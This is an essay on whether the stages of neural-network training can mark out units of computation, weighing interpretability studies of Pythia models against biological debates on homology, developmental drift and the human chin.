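# Developmental origin during training as a criterion for units of computation in neural networks

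## What it would mean for a training stage to mark out a unit

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets from examples. Because nobody writes the program's parts by hand, there is no list of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour, try to find the parts after training.

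Some structures inside neural networks form during short, recognisable periods of training. According to the developmental criterion, forming in such a period either makes a structure a unit of computation or shows that it is one. A unit here is a part of a trained network that does one job and is distinct from the rest for reasons other than the observer's convenience. The idea has a long precedent in biology, where embryologists asked whether the way an organ develops determines which organ it is.

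### How training builds a network

Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do this computation. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from a noun to a later pronoun that refers to it, while MLPs work on each position separately. Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released for study, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 components.

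The weights are the numbers that fix what each component computes, and they start out random. Training then repeats one small operation a great many times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the procedure computes the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. For one token the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. At a probability of one half the loss is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight slightly downhill:

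new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule refers to heads, circuits or any other part.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Pythia-1B has 154 of them, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. A seed is the random starting point of a run. Runs with different seeds share no earlier weights, even if the finished models are similar. A stage is a period of training distinguished from the periods before and after it by some measured quantity, such as the loss. A phase change is a rapid change in a network's behaviour or internal structure during training.

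In ablation, researchers switch off a component or replace its output and see what stops working, to find out what the component does. Patching is a related method that copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and stores the output of one component, then runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum and pastes the stored output in. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component has a causal role in recalling the city.

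A single component rarely performs a whole task alone, so researchers usually study circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation: a set of components, and the connections that carry information between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour. The best-known circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

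### Why the parts are hard to find

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate what finding a circuit involves. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets and had it predict the right closing bracket. They set the output of each of the model's 144 components to zero in turn, then restored components one at a time to a damaged model until it had recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct bracket. Further tests let them assign roles to 26 components. Some encode the bracket just read, some keep a record of which brackets are still open, some read off the type now required, and the last ones shape the answer. When they removed the directions carrying the record of open brackets, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it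 between 58.4% and 62.6%.

This is strong evidence that the 26 components perform the task. It leaves open whether they are one unit, several, or part of a larger unit that also handles quotation marks and indented code. Ablation alone will not settle this, partly because components compensate for one another. In the same circuit, switching off all eight first-layer heads together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from switching off each one alone.

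The architecture is no better a guide to the units of computation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond to functions. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or contribute to a function that is spread across many neurons.

So researchers begin from a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the common workflow, which starts with choosing a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. This is reasonable, because a sharply defined behaviour gives a circuit that people can read, and working out everything a language model does on all its training text is infeasible. But the result is a circuit for the chosen task, and it can be sensitive to how the researcher posed that task. *Certified Circuits*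 (2026) describes a result in which one automatic method returned markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when the prompts defining it were paraphrased. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to start without a human concept as an unsolved problem.

Williams and colleagues would say that some of this worry is misplaced. On the philosophical account they favour, a mechanism is always the mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and explanation should start with choosing the phenomenon. They reject what they call the One True Decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. Similarly, a division of a network is good if it helps people to predict, intervene and understand. I do not think this rules out units, and the biological comparison suggests why. A heart is a better part than the left half of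 a heart plus one kidney, whatever the biologist is studying.

The developmental criterion is appealing because training is over before anyone chooses a task. If a network's history already divides into parts, those parts don't depend on the researcher's interests. But someone still has to choose the quantity that marks a stage. Barez and colleagues review a dispute on this point: a model's score for exactly correct answers can jump while the probability it gives to those answers rises smoothly, so the jump comes from the scoring method. A smooth overall loss can also hide abrupt gains in particular skills, which show up only when researchers break the loss down by type of example.

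### The argument from just-so stories

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Naomi Saphra, who researches how language models train, argues for studying a network's training history. She opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was graciously hosting an honoured guest. Knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved suggests instead that the host is being tricked. Saphra argues that people who study only the finished network are in the same position as those early birdwatchers. They see a striking pattern and assign it a purpose, but have no way to tell whether their explanation is correct or merely appealing.

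Evolution suggests other ways to interpret such a pattern. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and no longer serve its original function. It may depend on something that developed earlier, as a complex eye depends on a simpler ability to sense light. Structures may also compete, as when an animal with a keen nose comes to rely less on its eyes. Some may be by-products of training, which Saphra compares to junk DNA.

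Saphra gives two reasons to doubt that ablation is enough to identify the parts of a network that contribute to its behavior. Interventions usually make slight changes to specific units, so they miss interactions between units. They also put the network into conditions that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the part being tested. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she also argued for looking at training, because if a structure is responsible for a function, one would expect the two to arise together.

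Saphra's best example concerns selective neurons, which respond strongly to images of one class, such as cats. A network performed better when researchers prevented it from developing these neurons, even though they look like exactly what an image classifier needs. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, cites later work that explains the neurons as a leftover from early training. The example strongly supports Saphra's argument, but it poses a difficulty for the stronger forms of the developmental criterion, because the neurons have a traceable origin in a particular part of training and do no useful job in the finished network.

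The essay in The Gradient also uses training history to answer a smaller question. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers from many seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been a real alternative solution, or it might have held only slow runs that would eventually join the better cluster. Distinguishing these possibilities required checkpoints from during training, because the finished models were consistent with both. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over.

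Saphra accepts that some claims don't require knowing how something developed. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew how either evolved, and a researcher can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to some property. She also writes that causal claims "require interventions", and that those based on observing training may need experiments to confirm them. She proposes only that researchers run the same analysis on several checkpoints and see whether the explanation still holds.

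### Training as a transcript

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They suggested that researchers organise the study of a network around the sudden changes in its training, and understand its structure one change at a time. Their reasons were that such changes exist, are easy to detect, and may be similar from one network to the next, much as every mouse is unique but its organs fit together in the same way.

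Hoogland and colleagues drew their guiding analogy from the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, under which a program in a certain simple language is the same thing as a record of how it was built from basic pieces by fixed rules. They hoped to treat the history of a network's changes as a similar record, with each change in the role of a rule. The network's underlying "program" would then be some combination of this record and a body of learned knowledge that varies more from case to case.

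Gradient descent doesn't guarantee what the image suggests, because later training can overwrite what earlier training built, whereas a logical construction keeps every step in the finished product. The authors also acknowledge a gap between their mathematics and actual training. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics in which a phase transition is a shift in a probability distribution over all possible weights, but a training run is a single path through those weights. They called it a "conjecture" that most of the sudden changes people see in training are phase transitions in the mathematical sense.

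Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways in which the programme could fail, and each would damage the developmental criterion differently.

- **Too infrequent.** Only a small share of the important structures form in sudden changes, and the rest arrive gradually. The criterion would then miss most units.
- **Too frequent.** Some subset of the weights is changing abruptly almost all the time, and nobody can sort the changes that matter from the others.
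- **Too large.** A single change involves most of the network, so that knowing when it happened does little to narrow down where.
- **Too isolated.** The structures are real and form as hoped, but nobody can fit them together into an account of the whole model.

They argued against the third of these by pointing to evidence that learning is local. Networks can perform very well even when training can adjust them along only a few directions, and people can often delete many weights from a trained network with little loss in performance. But large-scale changes do occur. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows Pythia-1.4B across 19 checkpoints and finds that two measures of how the model's internal states move through the deep layers jump together between steps 256 and 512. This jump marks a sharp stage in training but doesn't pick out any particular part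 of the network.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a later review of the post by Hoogland and colleagues, called the agenda one of the most interesting in her field but doubted that phase transitions deserved the central place. She argued that singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise to new cases, whether or not sudden changes play any special part, and that such an explanation would matter more. She also wanted a theory of how the idealised statistics relate to real gradient descent. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He argued that a safety team must catch sudden changes because, unlike gradual ones, they give observers no time to see where a model is heading. He may well be right, but his argument is a reason to watch for phase changes even if none of them ever marks out a unit.

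Three years on, the programme has better tools, but its central hypothesis remains open. Timaeus, the organisation behind it, reported in *Timaeus in 2024* that its techniques now ran on models with billions of weights, and described its aim more broadly as understanding how training data gives rise to behaviour. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how a small model's components respond to different kinds of token as training proceeds. The map looked similar across four seeds and revealed a previously unnoticed cluster of responses to spaces and line breaks. Watching development therefore works as a way to find candidate units. But the points on the map are pieces of text, so a cluster of them does not directly specify a set of weights.

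Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers detect a change after training and match it to an event they already know about. Nobody has yet used these measurements to predict such a transition before it happened.

The bracket study provides a more direct check. At every checkpoint, Ji and colleagues measured how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in one component's weights, and compared this with the effect of ablating that component. Changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. When they replaced each component's own ablation record with the typical record for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects changes shared across components. A count of the tightly constrained directions in a component's weights was specific to that component, but within the bracket circuit it hardly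 followed the growth in each component's causal effect (0.09). These results come from one model on one artificial task, but they suggest that measurements of training can show accurately when a change happens without showing clearly which part of the model changed.

### Three claims of different strength

Using development to identify units can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support another.

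The constitutive claim is that origin makes something a unit, in the same way that a banknote is genuine because of where it came from and even a perfect copy is a forgery. Researchers can write a small transformer's weights directly from a known algorithm, without training, and such models are used to test circuit-finding methods. The parts of these models do definite jobs, but the constitutive claim has the strange implication that none of them are units, because they have no training history. A defender could restrict the claim to trained networks, but would then need to explain why two parts with identical weights and effects should differ in status.

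The sufficiency claim is that forming in a recognisable stage is enough to *show* that something is a unit, whatever makes it one. A counterexample would be a structure that forms in a clear stage but has no function of its own, and selective neurons are at least close to being one. Hand-written transformers are not counterexamples, because the claim does not require every unit to form in a stage.

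The clue claim says only that a stage raises the probability of a unit. Probability theory gives this an exact form:

odds of a unit, given a stage = prior odds × P(stage | unit) / P(stage | no unit).

If P(stage | unit) / P(stage | no unit) is above 1, a stage is evidence of a unit. If P(stage | no unit) is zero, a stage proves that there is a unit, so the sufficiency claim is true. The present evidence has a weakness because researchers have mostly started with structures they already believed were units, such as induction heads, and searched the checkpoints for a stage. This helps them estimate P(stage | unit). To estimate P(stage | no unit), they would also need to search for stages that produced no unit, and few people have reason to publish those.

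Saphra's essay supports only the clue claim. Hoogland and colleagues' position is less clear. Their practical aims, to detect changes and locate them in a subset of the weights, require only a good clue, but their image of the transcript suggests the constitutive claim. Barez and colleagues report a proposal that a structure is a strong candidate for a separate mechanism if it shows a sudden change in training, a trend that emerges as models get larger, and distinct clusters of solutions across seeds. The proposal therefore doesn't treat a sudden change as sufficient on its own.

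### Four tests

The field has no agreed way to grade such claims, so the rest of this report uses four tests. Each checks for something a training stage would have to do if it marked out a unit. The constitutive claim requires a stage to pass at least the first two, because an origin can hardly be what makes something a unit if it leaves open which weights belong to the unit or how many units there are. The clue claim can hold even if stages often fail the tests.

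A training stage doesn't by itself determine which weights belong to a unit, because gradient descent adjusts weights all over the network during any period of training. A natural way to pick out the relevant weights is to look for the components whose measurements changed most. This can mislead, because a component's measurements can change largely as a result of changes to weights elsewhere in the network. When Ji and colleagues divided up the changes in their measure of a component's sensitivity, the component's own weights accounted for only 0.21 of the total, while weights earlier in the network contributed 0.35 and weights later in it 0.44.

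Training stages may not match units one to one. Several heads with different functions can specialise in the same window of training, as Barez and colleagues note, so a single stage can cover several units. One structure may also take two stages to form. If researchers can count the units correctly only by examining what each head does, they are identifying units by function, and the stage is just a convenient label.

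**Persistence** matters because we learn little about the finished network from a unit that disappears soon after it forms. A structure can keep its weights, function or algorithm without keeping the other two. For example, an attention head may take on a new function, or an algorithm may continue in different heads. Biderman and colleagues argue that where individual neurons come and go, a claim about one numbered neuron is at the wrong level of description, and that a scientific theory should describe what stays constant. Researchers also have to choose what counts as the same when they compare seeds, and averaging over runs assumes in advance that the differences between them are noise.

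If a training stage marks out a unit, blocking that stage should remove that unit and only that unit. Ablating a structure in the finished model shows that the model now relies on it, but not whether its formation gave rise to the ability. To test that, researchers have to intervene in training. The cleanest design continues training twice from the same checkpoint, changes one factor in one of the runs and compares the results. It is harder to show that blocking the stage removes only one unit. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which poor data early in training left permanent deficits, while equally poor data later did not. These results show that the early period mattered, but a network that missed it may lack far more than one part, because a period can affect everything that comes after it.

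## Homologous organs that develop in different ways

Biologists faced a similar problem earlier. To compare a bat with a whale, they have to decide which of their parts correspond, and many hoped that embryos would settle the question. They call this correspondence homology. In the 1840s the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologous organ as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". By this definition a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are the same organ, even though bats use it to fly and whales to swim.

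Owen's contemporaries explained this sameness by a shared body plan. After Darwin, biologists explained it by common ancestry instead: two organs are homologous if both descend from the same organ in an ancestor. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues point out in *On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) that this changed the explanation of sameness but provided no new way to detect it. Biologists continued to compare adult structure and embryonic development, and the two comparisons often gave conflicting results.

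The glossary in the sixth edition of *The Origin of Species* (1872), which W. S. Dallas wrote at Darwin's request, defines homology as the relation between parts that "results from their development from corresponding embryonic parts". The entry gives the human arm, the foreleg of a quadruped and the wing of a bird as examples, and does not mention ancestors. This is the biological form of the constitutive claim, that two organs are the same because of where in the embryo they came from. Brigandt (2006), in *Homology and Heterochrony*, explains that this seemed natural because many nineteenth-century biologists believed that a growing embryo repeats the history of its ancestors, so they saw little difference between a shared starting point in the embryo and a shared ancestor.

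Homology concerns sameness between organisms, whereas units are parts of a single network, so a conclusion about homology does not automatically apply to units. Organisms also share ancestors, unlike training runs from separate seeds. But biologists can compare bodies only after dividing them into characters, the parts or properties they treat as single items, and they have used development both to make these divisions and to judge which characters are homologous.

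### The criteria that de Beer rejected

In 1915 the German embryologist Hans Spemann argued against defining organs by their origin, using a case that involves only one animal. If an experimenter removes the lens from the eye of certain amphibians, a new lens grows from a different source than the first. The new lens is clearly the same organ as the old one, but a definition by origin implies that it is not.

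Gavin de Beer, a British embryologist who had visited Spemann's laboratory, took the argument much further in a 1938 essay and in *Homology, An Unsolved Problem* (1971). He examined three developmental criteria for homology and rejected all of them.

According to the oldest criterion, homologous organs come from the same germ layer, one of the few distinct layers of cells in an early embryo. De Beer's observations contradicted this, and Brigandt recounts a related example, the vertebrate gut. Biologists consider it the same organ in all vertebrates, although sharks form it from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity, lampreys from the floor, amphibians from both, and reptiles from the embryonic disc.

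Identifying an organ by the tissue that induces it seemed more promising, but the lens is again a counterexample. In embryonic induction, a signal from one tissue causes a neighbouring tissue to develop into an organ, and even frogs of the same genus differ in whether their lenses need this signal.

Control by the same gene is neither sufficient nor necessary for organs to be homologous. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, one gene can cause an extra antenna to grow where an eye should be, although antennae and eyes are not homologous. A gene that produces a crest of feathers in some fowl produces a brain hernia and a swollen skull in others. Conversely, a fly can lack the normal form of the *eyeless* gene and still grow eyes, apparently because other genes "deputize" for it, as de Beer put it.

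De Beer concluded that biologists should identify homologous organs by comparing anatomy, above all an organ's position relative to its neighbours and the intermediate forms that connect one version of it to another. This left him with the question of what mechanism keeps producing homologous organs if their sameness doesn't come from the same genes. He posed it in 1938 and still considered it open in 1971.

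Hall and Hanken (2023) reassess de Beer's work in *Modularity, homology, heterochrony* and write that all three criteria "have stood the test of time". This is surprising, because de Beer rejected the criteria, and Hall and Hanken's own evidence does not support using them as definitions. The bones of the skull come from two populations of embryonic cells, the neural crest and the mesoderm. Which cells form which parts of the skull is the same in mice, chickens and axolotls (a type of salamander) but different in the clawed frog *Xenopus*, with little or no corresponding change in the adult bones.

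The criteria are still useful as evidence, however. Researchers can now genetically mark embryonic cells in mice and trace which bones they form. Hall and Hanken cite the results as confirmation that the vertebrae and the neighbouring parts of the skull are not homologous, contrary to an old theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae.

### The vulva of two nematodes

De Beer argued from organs whose molecular workings nobody understood at the time. The vulva of nematodes, the opening through which these small roundworms lay their eggs, is a comparable case that biologists now understand in much more detail. Wang and Sommer (2011), in *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction*, compared *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a standard laboratory animal, with *Pristionchus pacificus*. The two species last shared an ancestor about 250 to 420 million years ago.

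In both worms the vulva grows from the same three cells, which lie in a row on the underside of the larva. The middle cell takes on a different fate from the two outer cells, and this pattern is the same in both worms, but the signal that starts the process differs between the two species.

In *C. elegans*, a single cell in the developing gonad releases epidermal growth factor (EGF). Proteins including RAS relay this signal inside the middle vulval precursor cell, which then signals to its neighbours. Wnt proteins, a separate family of signals, mainly have other functions in this worm's vulva, such as keeping the precursor cells able to respond. In *P. pacificus*, Wnt proteins induce the vulva.

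The evidence comes from disabling parts of the system, alone and in combination, and counting the worms that still form a vulva. The table gives results for *P. pacificus*. The genes *egl-20* and *mom-2* encode Wnt proteins, *lin-18* encodes a receptor for Wnt signals, and *bar-1* encodes β-catenin, which relays the signal inside the cell. Worms not counted in either of the last two columns had an incomplete or abnormal vulva.

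| What the worms lacked | Worms examined | Normal vulva | No vulva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Gonad, from hatching | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| *bar-1* | 118 | 0% | 99% |
| *egl-20* | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| *mom-2* | 56 | 83% | 0% |
| *lin-18* | 43 | 93% | 0% |
| *mom-2* and *lin-18* | 62 | 2% | 39% |
| *mom-2*, *lin-18* and *egl-20* | 52 | 0% | 60% |

Without β-catenin, almost every worm fails to form a vulva, as if it had no gonad. *C. elegans* mutants with a broken Wnt pathway do not lose induction in this way. Disabling only *egl-20* would have suggested that it plays no part in the process, because other Wnt signals make up for its loss.

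The species differ in more than the signal they use. Receptors of the Frizzled family usually transmit Wnt signals, but in *P. pacificus* the Frizzled receptor LIN-17 inhibits them. Worms without working LIN-17 form vulva-like structures even after the gonad is destroyed, but not if they also lack the Wnt protein EGL-20. Wang and Sommer inferred that LIN-17 binds EGL-20 near its source in the tail and so keeps too much of it from reaching the precursor cells.

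If this is right, extra EGL-20 should produce extra vulval tissue. Wang and Sommer tested this in mutants that keep some cells that normally die in this species. When they used heat to switch on EGL-20 production, an average of 25% of the worms grew vulval tissue from these cells, compared with none of 32 worms without the added gene.

Later work suggests that the contrast between the species is less sharp. According to *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens* (2019), the roles of Wnt and EGF are partly mixed in *C. elegans*, where Wnt signals also help to induce the fate of the two outer cells. But the worms still differ in which signals they depend on. *Evolution of New cis-Regulatory Motifs Required for Cell-Specific Gene Expression in Caenorhabditis* (2016) reports that interfering with the EGF gene substantially reduced induction in two relatives of *C. elegans*,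 whereas biologists think the *P. pacificus* vulva does not need EGF at all.

The vulva is strong evidence against identifying an organ by the signal that induces it, but not against identifying it by its precursor cells, which have stayed the same for at least 250 million years. In the vertebrate gut, the embryonic source varies. So a biologist who wants to define organs by "the same development" must say which aspect of development has to be the same, and none of the obvious candidates works in every case.

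### How development drifts

Biologists call this developmental system drift, in which the genetic basis of a character changes over evolution while the character stays the same. The drift can be extensive. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, describe a comparison of mice, chickens and zebrafish, which all build their backbones from repeated blocks of embryonic tissue. Genes that switch on and off in rhythm help to set the boundaries between the blocks. Researchers found networks of 40 to 100 such genes in these species, but only versions of *Hes1* and *Hes5* were common to all three.

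Drift can happen without natural selection favoring it. Suppose an ancestor has two mechanisms, each able to produce the same organ alone. One group of descendants loses the first mechanism and another group loses the second. Neither loss affects the organ, so selection does not prevent it. The two groups then have the same organ but produce it by different mechanisms. Slightly harmful changes can also spread in small populations, where selection is weaker. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, add that populations already contain much of the genetic variation that drift requires, because variants can accumulate if they have no effect under ordinary conditions.

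Selection can also cause drift, because many genes affect more than one character. Suppose that a gene influences both A and B, and that a new environment favours a change in B. If a mutation in the gene produces that change but disrupts A, selection then favours further mutations that restore A. A ends up looking as it did before, but with a different genetic basis. This adaptive route requires A to be sensitive to genetic change, since selection can favour a repair only if it affects A, whereas the neutral route requires A to be insensitive. Simulations suggest that adaptive drift can be faster, but in most known cases nobody has established which route occurred.

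Selection protects the finished organ, and in the adaptive case this protection drives the replacement of the mechanism that produces it. This weakens the argument that the most important organs should have the most stable development because selection protects them.

Drift also requires something that stays the same. Many of the segments along an insect's body correspond from one species to another, but some insects form their segments one after another and others form them all at once. The segments are therefore conserved even though the process that forms them is not. McColgan and DiFrisco would call a change in the underlying genes drift in the basis of the segments, but not in the basis of the process, because the process itself has changed. The statement that "segmentation is conserved" is neither true nor false until someone specifies whether it refers to the segments or the process.

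### The same gene in different organs

Different organs can also share part of their development. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) gives the example of the gene *Distal-less*, which has a role in the development of butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of four-legged vertebrates. Nobody considers an eyespot and a leg the same organ. The gene is much older than any of these structures, and it took on new roles in separate lineages.

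The gene *Pax6* is more likely to mislead, because the organs it helps to build are alike. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, both have eyes that work like a camera, and *Pax6* contributes to both. But the evolutionary tree indicates that their common ancestor had no camera eye, and the two kinds of eye differ in details of structure and development. Both groups inherited the gene from that ancestor. Biologists use the term deep homology for cases like this, in which unrelated organs contain homologous components.

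McCune and Schimenti avoid much of the confusion by requiring anyone who claims that two structures are homologous to state what they are homologous *as*. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings, because the common ancestor of birds and bats had forelimbs but could not fly.

These cases also show that if a gene contributes to many unrelated organs, its presence in two more is weak evidence that those two are homologous. A shared network of interacting genes is stronger evidence because a whole network is less likely to turn up twice by chance. Some biologists have proposed that a core network of this kind gives each character its identity.

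### The case for position

Some biologists think de Beer's successors have given up too much. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026), in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, defend a developmental criterion based on position. They begin with the developmental field, a region of the embryo whose cells communicate with one another and together build a particular part of the body. A field can repair considerable damage. For example, if the left half of one segment of the embryonic brain is missing, the right half can regenerate it. But if an experimenter removes a whole field, everything it would have built is lost.

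Two brain regions are field-homologous if they develop from fields that have the same position in the vertebrate body plan and similar active developmental genes. The adult regions don't have to look alike. Puelles and Garcia-Calero imagine a mammal whose pretectum, a region of the forebrain, has three more distinct clusters of neurons than a bird's. The clusters cannot all correspond one to one, but the pretectum as a whole is the same region in both animals.

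Puelles and Garcia-Calero used this approach to look for a bird claustrum, a structure that lies deep beneath one area of the cortex in mammals and that birds were thought to lack. They searched the corresponding region of the bird brain for cells with the right gene activity and found what they take to be the claustrum. A search for similar anatomy would probably have missed it, because it lies close to the surface and its connections may differ from those of the mammalian claustrum.

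Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt, who study the evolution of brains, argue that biologists should assess homology separately in genes, embryos and adults, since different genes and processes can produce the same adult organ. Puelles and Garcia-Calero reply that this approach requires similar mechanisms, whereas Owen required only that the part be the same and allowed any amount of dissimilarity. They think that a field reaches its usual result by a variety of routes, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature through changes in the weather.

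This is a good answer to de Beer's points about induction and genes because it explains how an organ can stay the same while its mechanism varies, which is close to the question he left open. It is less effective for the gut, where the position of the source itself varies. When fields don't match, Puelles and Garcia-Calero advise using the nearest larger field that does. That is sensible, but a criterion is hard to refute if one can always switch to a larger region. Taken far enough, this makes any two vertebrates homologous as wholes, and Puelles and Garcia-Calero leave it to the observer to decide whether to go that far.

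Faunes and colleagues argue for a rival criterion, which identifies a region of the adult brain by its connections to other regions and to the sense organs and muscles. Their example is the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large structure in the brains of birds and reptiles. Its connections resemble those of the mammalian cortex, but studies of gene activity in embryos suggested that it corresponds to the amygdala or the claustrum. Newer genetic evidence again favoured the cortex. Puelles and Garcia-Calero suspect that similar connections may have evolved more than once. Biologists cannot settle the dispute with fossils because brains do not fossilise, and they do not even agree on which plan of the brain to use when determining positions.

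### What development does establish

Development is more useful for dividing a single animal into parts than for deciding which parts of two animals are the same. An adult mammal's lower jaw is one bone, but Hall and Hanken describe how it grows from several populations of cells. These form the main body of the bone, the bone around the teeth and three projections at the back. Mice without the gene *Msx1* grow neither teeth nor the bone that supports them, but their three projections develop normally. Mice without the growth factor Tgf-β2 have smaller projections but normal teeth. Researchers have to look at the muscles to tell the projections apart. If a single muscle fails to form, only the projection it attaches to grows poorly.

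The jaw largely meets the four tests in the first section. Researchers can trace each part to its own cells, the parts are independent enough to vary separately in evolution, and blocking the development of one can leave the others intact. Counting the parts is harder because the number depends on the intervention. The gene knockouts separate the teeth from the projections, but only the muscles divide the projections into three. Even so, the jaw's history shows divisions that are not visible in the adult bone. The vulva is a less clear case because destroying the gonad prevents the vulva from forming but also leaves the worm without a gonad.

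Shared development is neither necessary nor sufficient for homology between species. Faunes and colleagues argue that even if the nervous systems of insects and vertebrates relied on different molecular mechanisms to distinguish back from belly, the two systems could still be homologous, because early mechanisms often change during evolution. Identical mechanisms would not show that the systems are homologous either, because one mechanism can produce different structures.

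Developmental origin can still be very good evidence of homology, as it is for two of the small bones in the mammalian middle ear. Anatomists hold that these correspond to the bones of the jaw joint in reptiles, although they look and function differently. In mouse embryos one of them, the malleus, develops from the same mass of cells as the cartilage of the lower jaw, and in several early fossil mammals a strip of bone still joins the ear bones to the jaw.

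## The human chin and later ways of dividing organisms into parts

The back of the lower jaw divides fairly cleanly into parts, but the front does not. The chin is a thickened projection of bone below the front teeth, and writers have thought it unique to humans since at least the eighteenth century, as the anthropologist John Hawks recounts in *What the heck are chins for?* Although it looks like a single trait, the bottom of the jaw may stick out only because the bone above it shrinks back. The chin would then be a part of the face only in a loose sense, as a by-product of that shrinkage.

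### Is the chin a part?

In *What is a trait?*, Meneganzin, Ramsey and DiFrisco (2024) compare four accounts of the chin. The simplest counts any bulge of bone at the front of the lower jaw as a chin. By this standard, some Neanderthals had the beginnings of one, and one anatomist has loosely described elephants as having chins too. The anthropologists Jeffrey Schwartz and Ian Tattersall require a raised shape like an upside-down T, with a vertical keel, a triangular base and a hollow on each side of the keel. Only *Homo sapiens* has all of these features. Other researchers measure the angle between the plane of the tooth sockets and a line down the front of the jaw, and take anything above 90 degrees as a sign of a chin.

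The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave the fourth account in 1979, when they used the chin as an example of a mistake. In modern humans alone, the region of the jaw around the teeth starts to lose bone after the first baby teeth appear. The main body of the jaw below it stays much as it was, so the lower edge projects. Lewontin had written a year earlier that "in an evolutionary sense the chin does not exist". He meant that it has no development of its own, so biologists should not ask what it evolved for.

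Meneganzin and colleagues think that these accounts partly answer different questions. Biologists *describe* a character when they single out a piece or property of an organism, *detect* it when they measure it, and *justify* it when they give a reason to treat it as a real part. The angle is mainly a way of detecting the bulge. Gould and Lewontin describe the same bulge but see no justification for calling it a trait.

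The same distinction applies to training stages. If a stage is a way of detecting units, researchers can ask how often it misses one or gives a false alarm, but that question makes no sense if a unit is by definition whatever forms in a stage. Meneganzin and colleagues illustrate this with temperature, noting that if temperature were nothing more than the bending of a metal strip, nobody could ask whether the strip measured it well. Anyone who holds the constitutive claim, that origin is what makes something a unit, therefore needs a reason to care about origin that doesn't come from measuring stages.

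Schwartz and Tattersall accept that a real part must develop independently, and think that the inverted T does. They found it in human fetuses from about the fifth month. But other researchers' later MRI scans of fetuses suggested that the T develops together with the tongue, the bone that supports it and the space at the back of the throat. Experts still disagree about how to interpret the scans. The case is a reason not to treat a structure's appearance at a definite stage as proof that it develops independently of what surrounds it.

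Other biologists have tried to explain the chin by its function. One idea is that it strengthens the jaw against the stress of chewing, but the bone is in the wrong place to do this efficiently, and people eat soft, cooked food. Another is that it evolved because it attracted mates. Men's chins tend to protrude more than women's, but a preference for one shape of chin does not explain why people have chins at all.

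The most recent evidence favours the by-product account. In February 2026, Noreen von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues published a study comparing humans with other apes, and found that most measures of the chin fit a model with no direct selection (Particle.news, *New Study Finds the Human Chin Is an Evolutionary Byproduct*). Some other regions of the human skull showed signs of direct selection. Earlier work on the angle had traced its increase back to early *Australopithecus* and found that the increase was too fast for random drift. These results can both be right. If selection favoured smaller teeth, the bone around them would have retreated and the angle would have grown without any selection for the chin itself.

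Meneganzin and colleagues propose a test, variational independence, that both sides could use. A genuine character varies as a whole and can vary more or less independently of its neighbours. Biologists should redescribe a feature as part of something larger if it changes only along with that larger thing, and split it if its pieces change separately. Meneganzin and colleagues consider passing this test necessary, but not always sufficient, to fully justify treating a feature as a character. The evidence can come from development, from differences between individuals and species, or from function.

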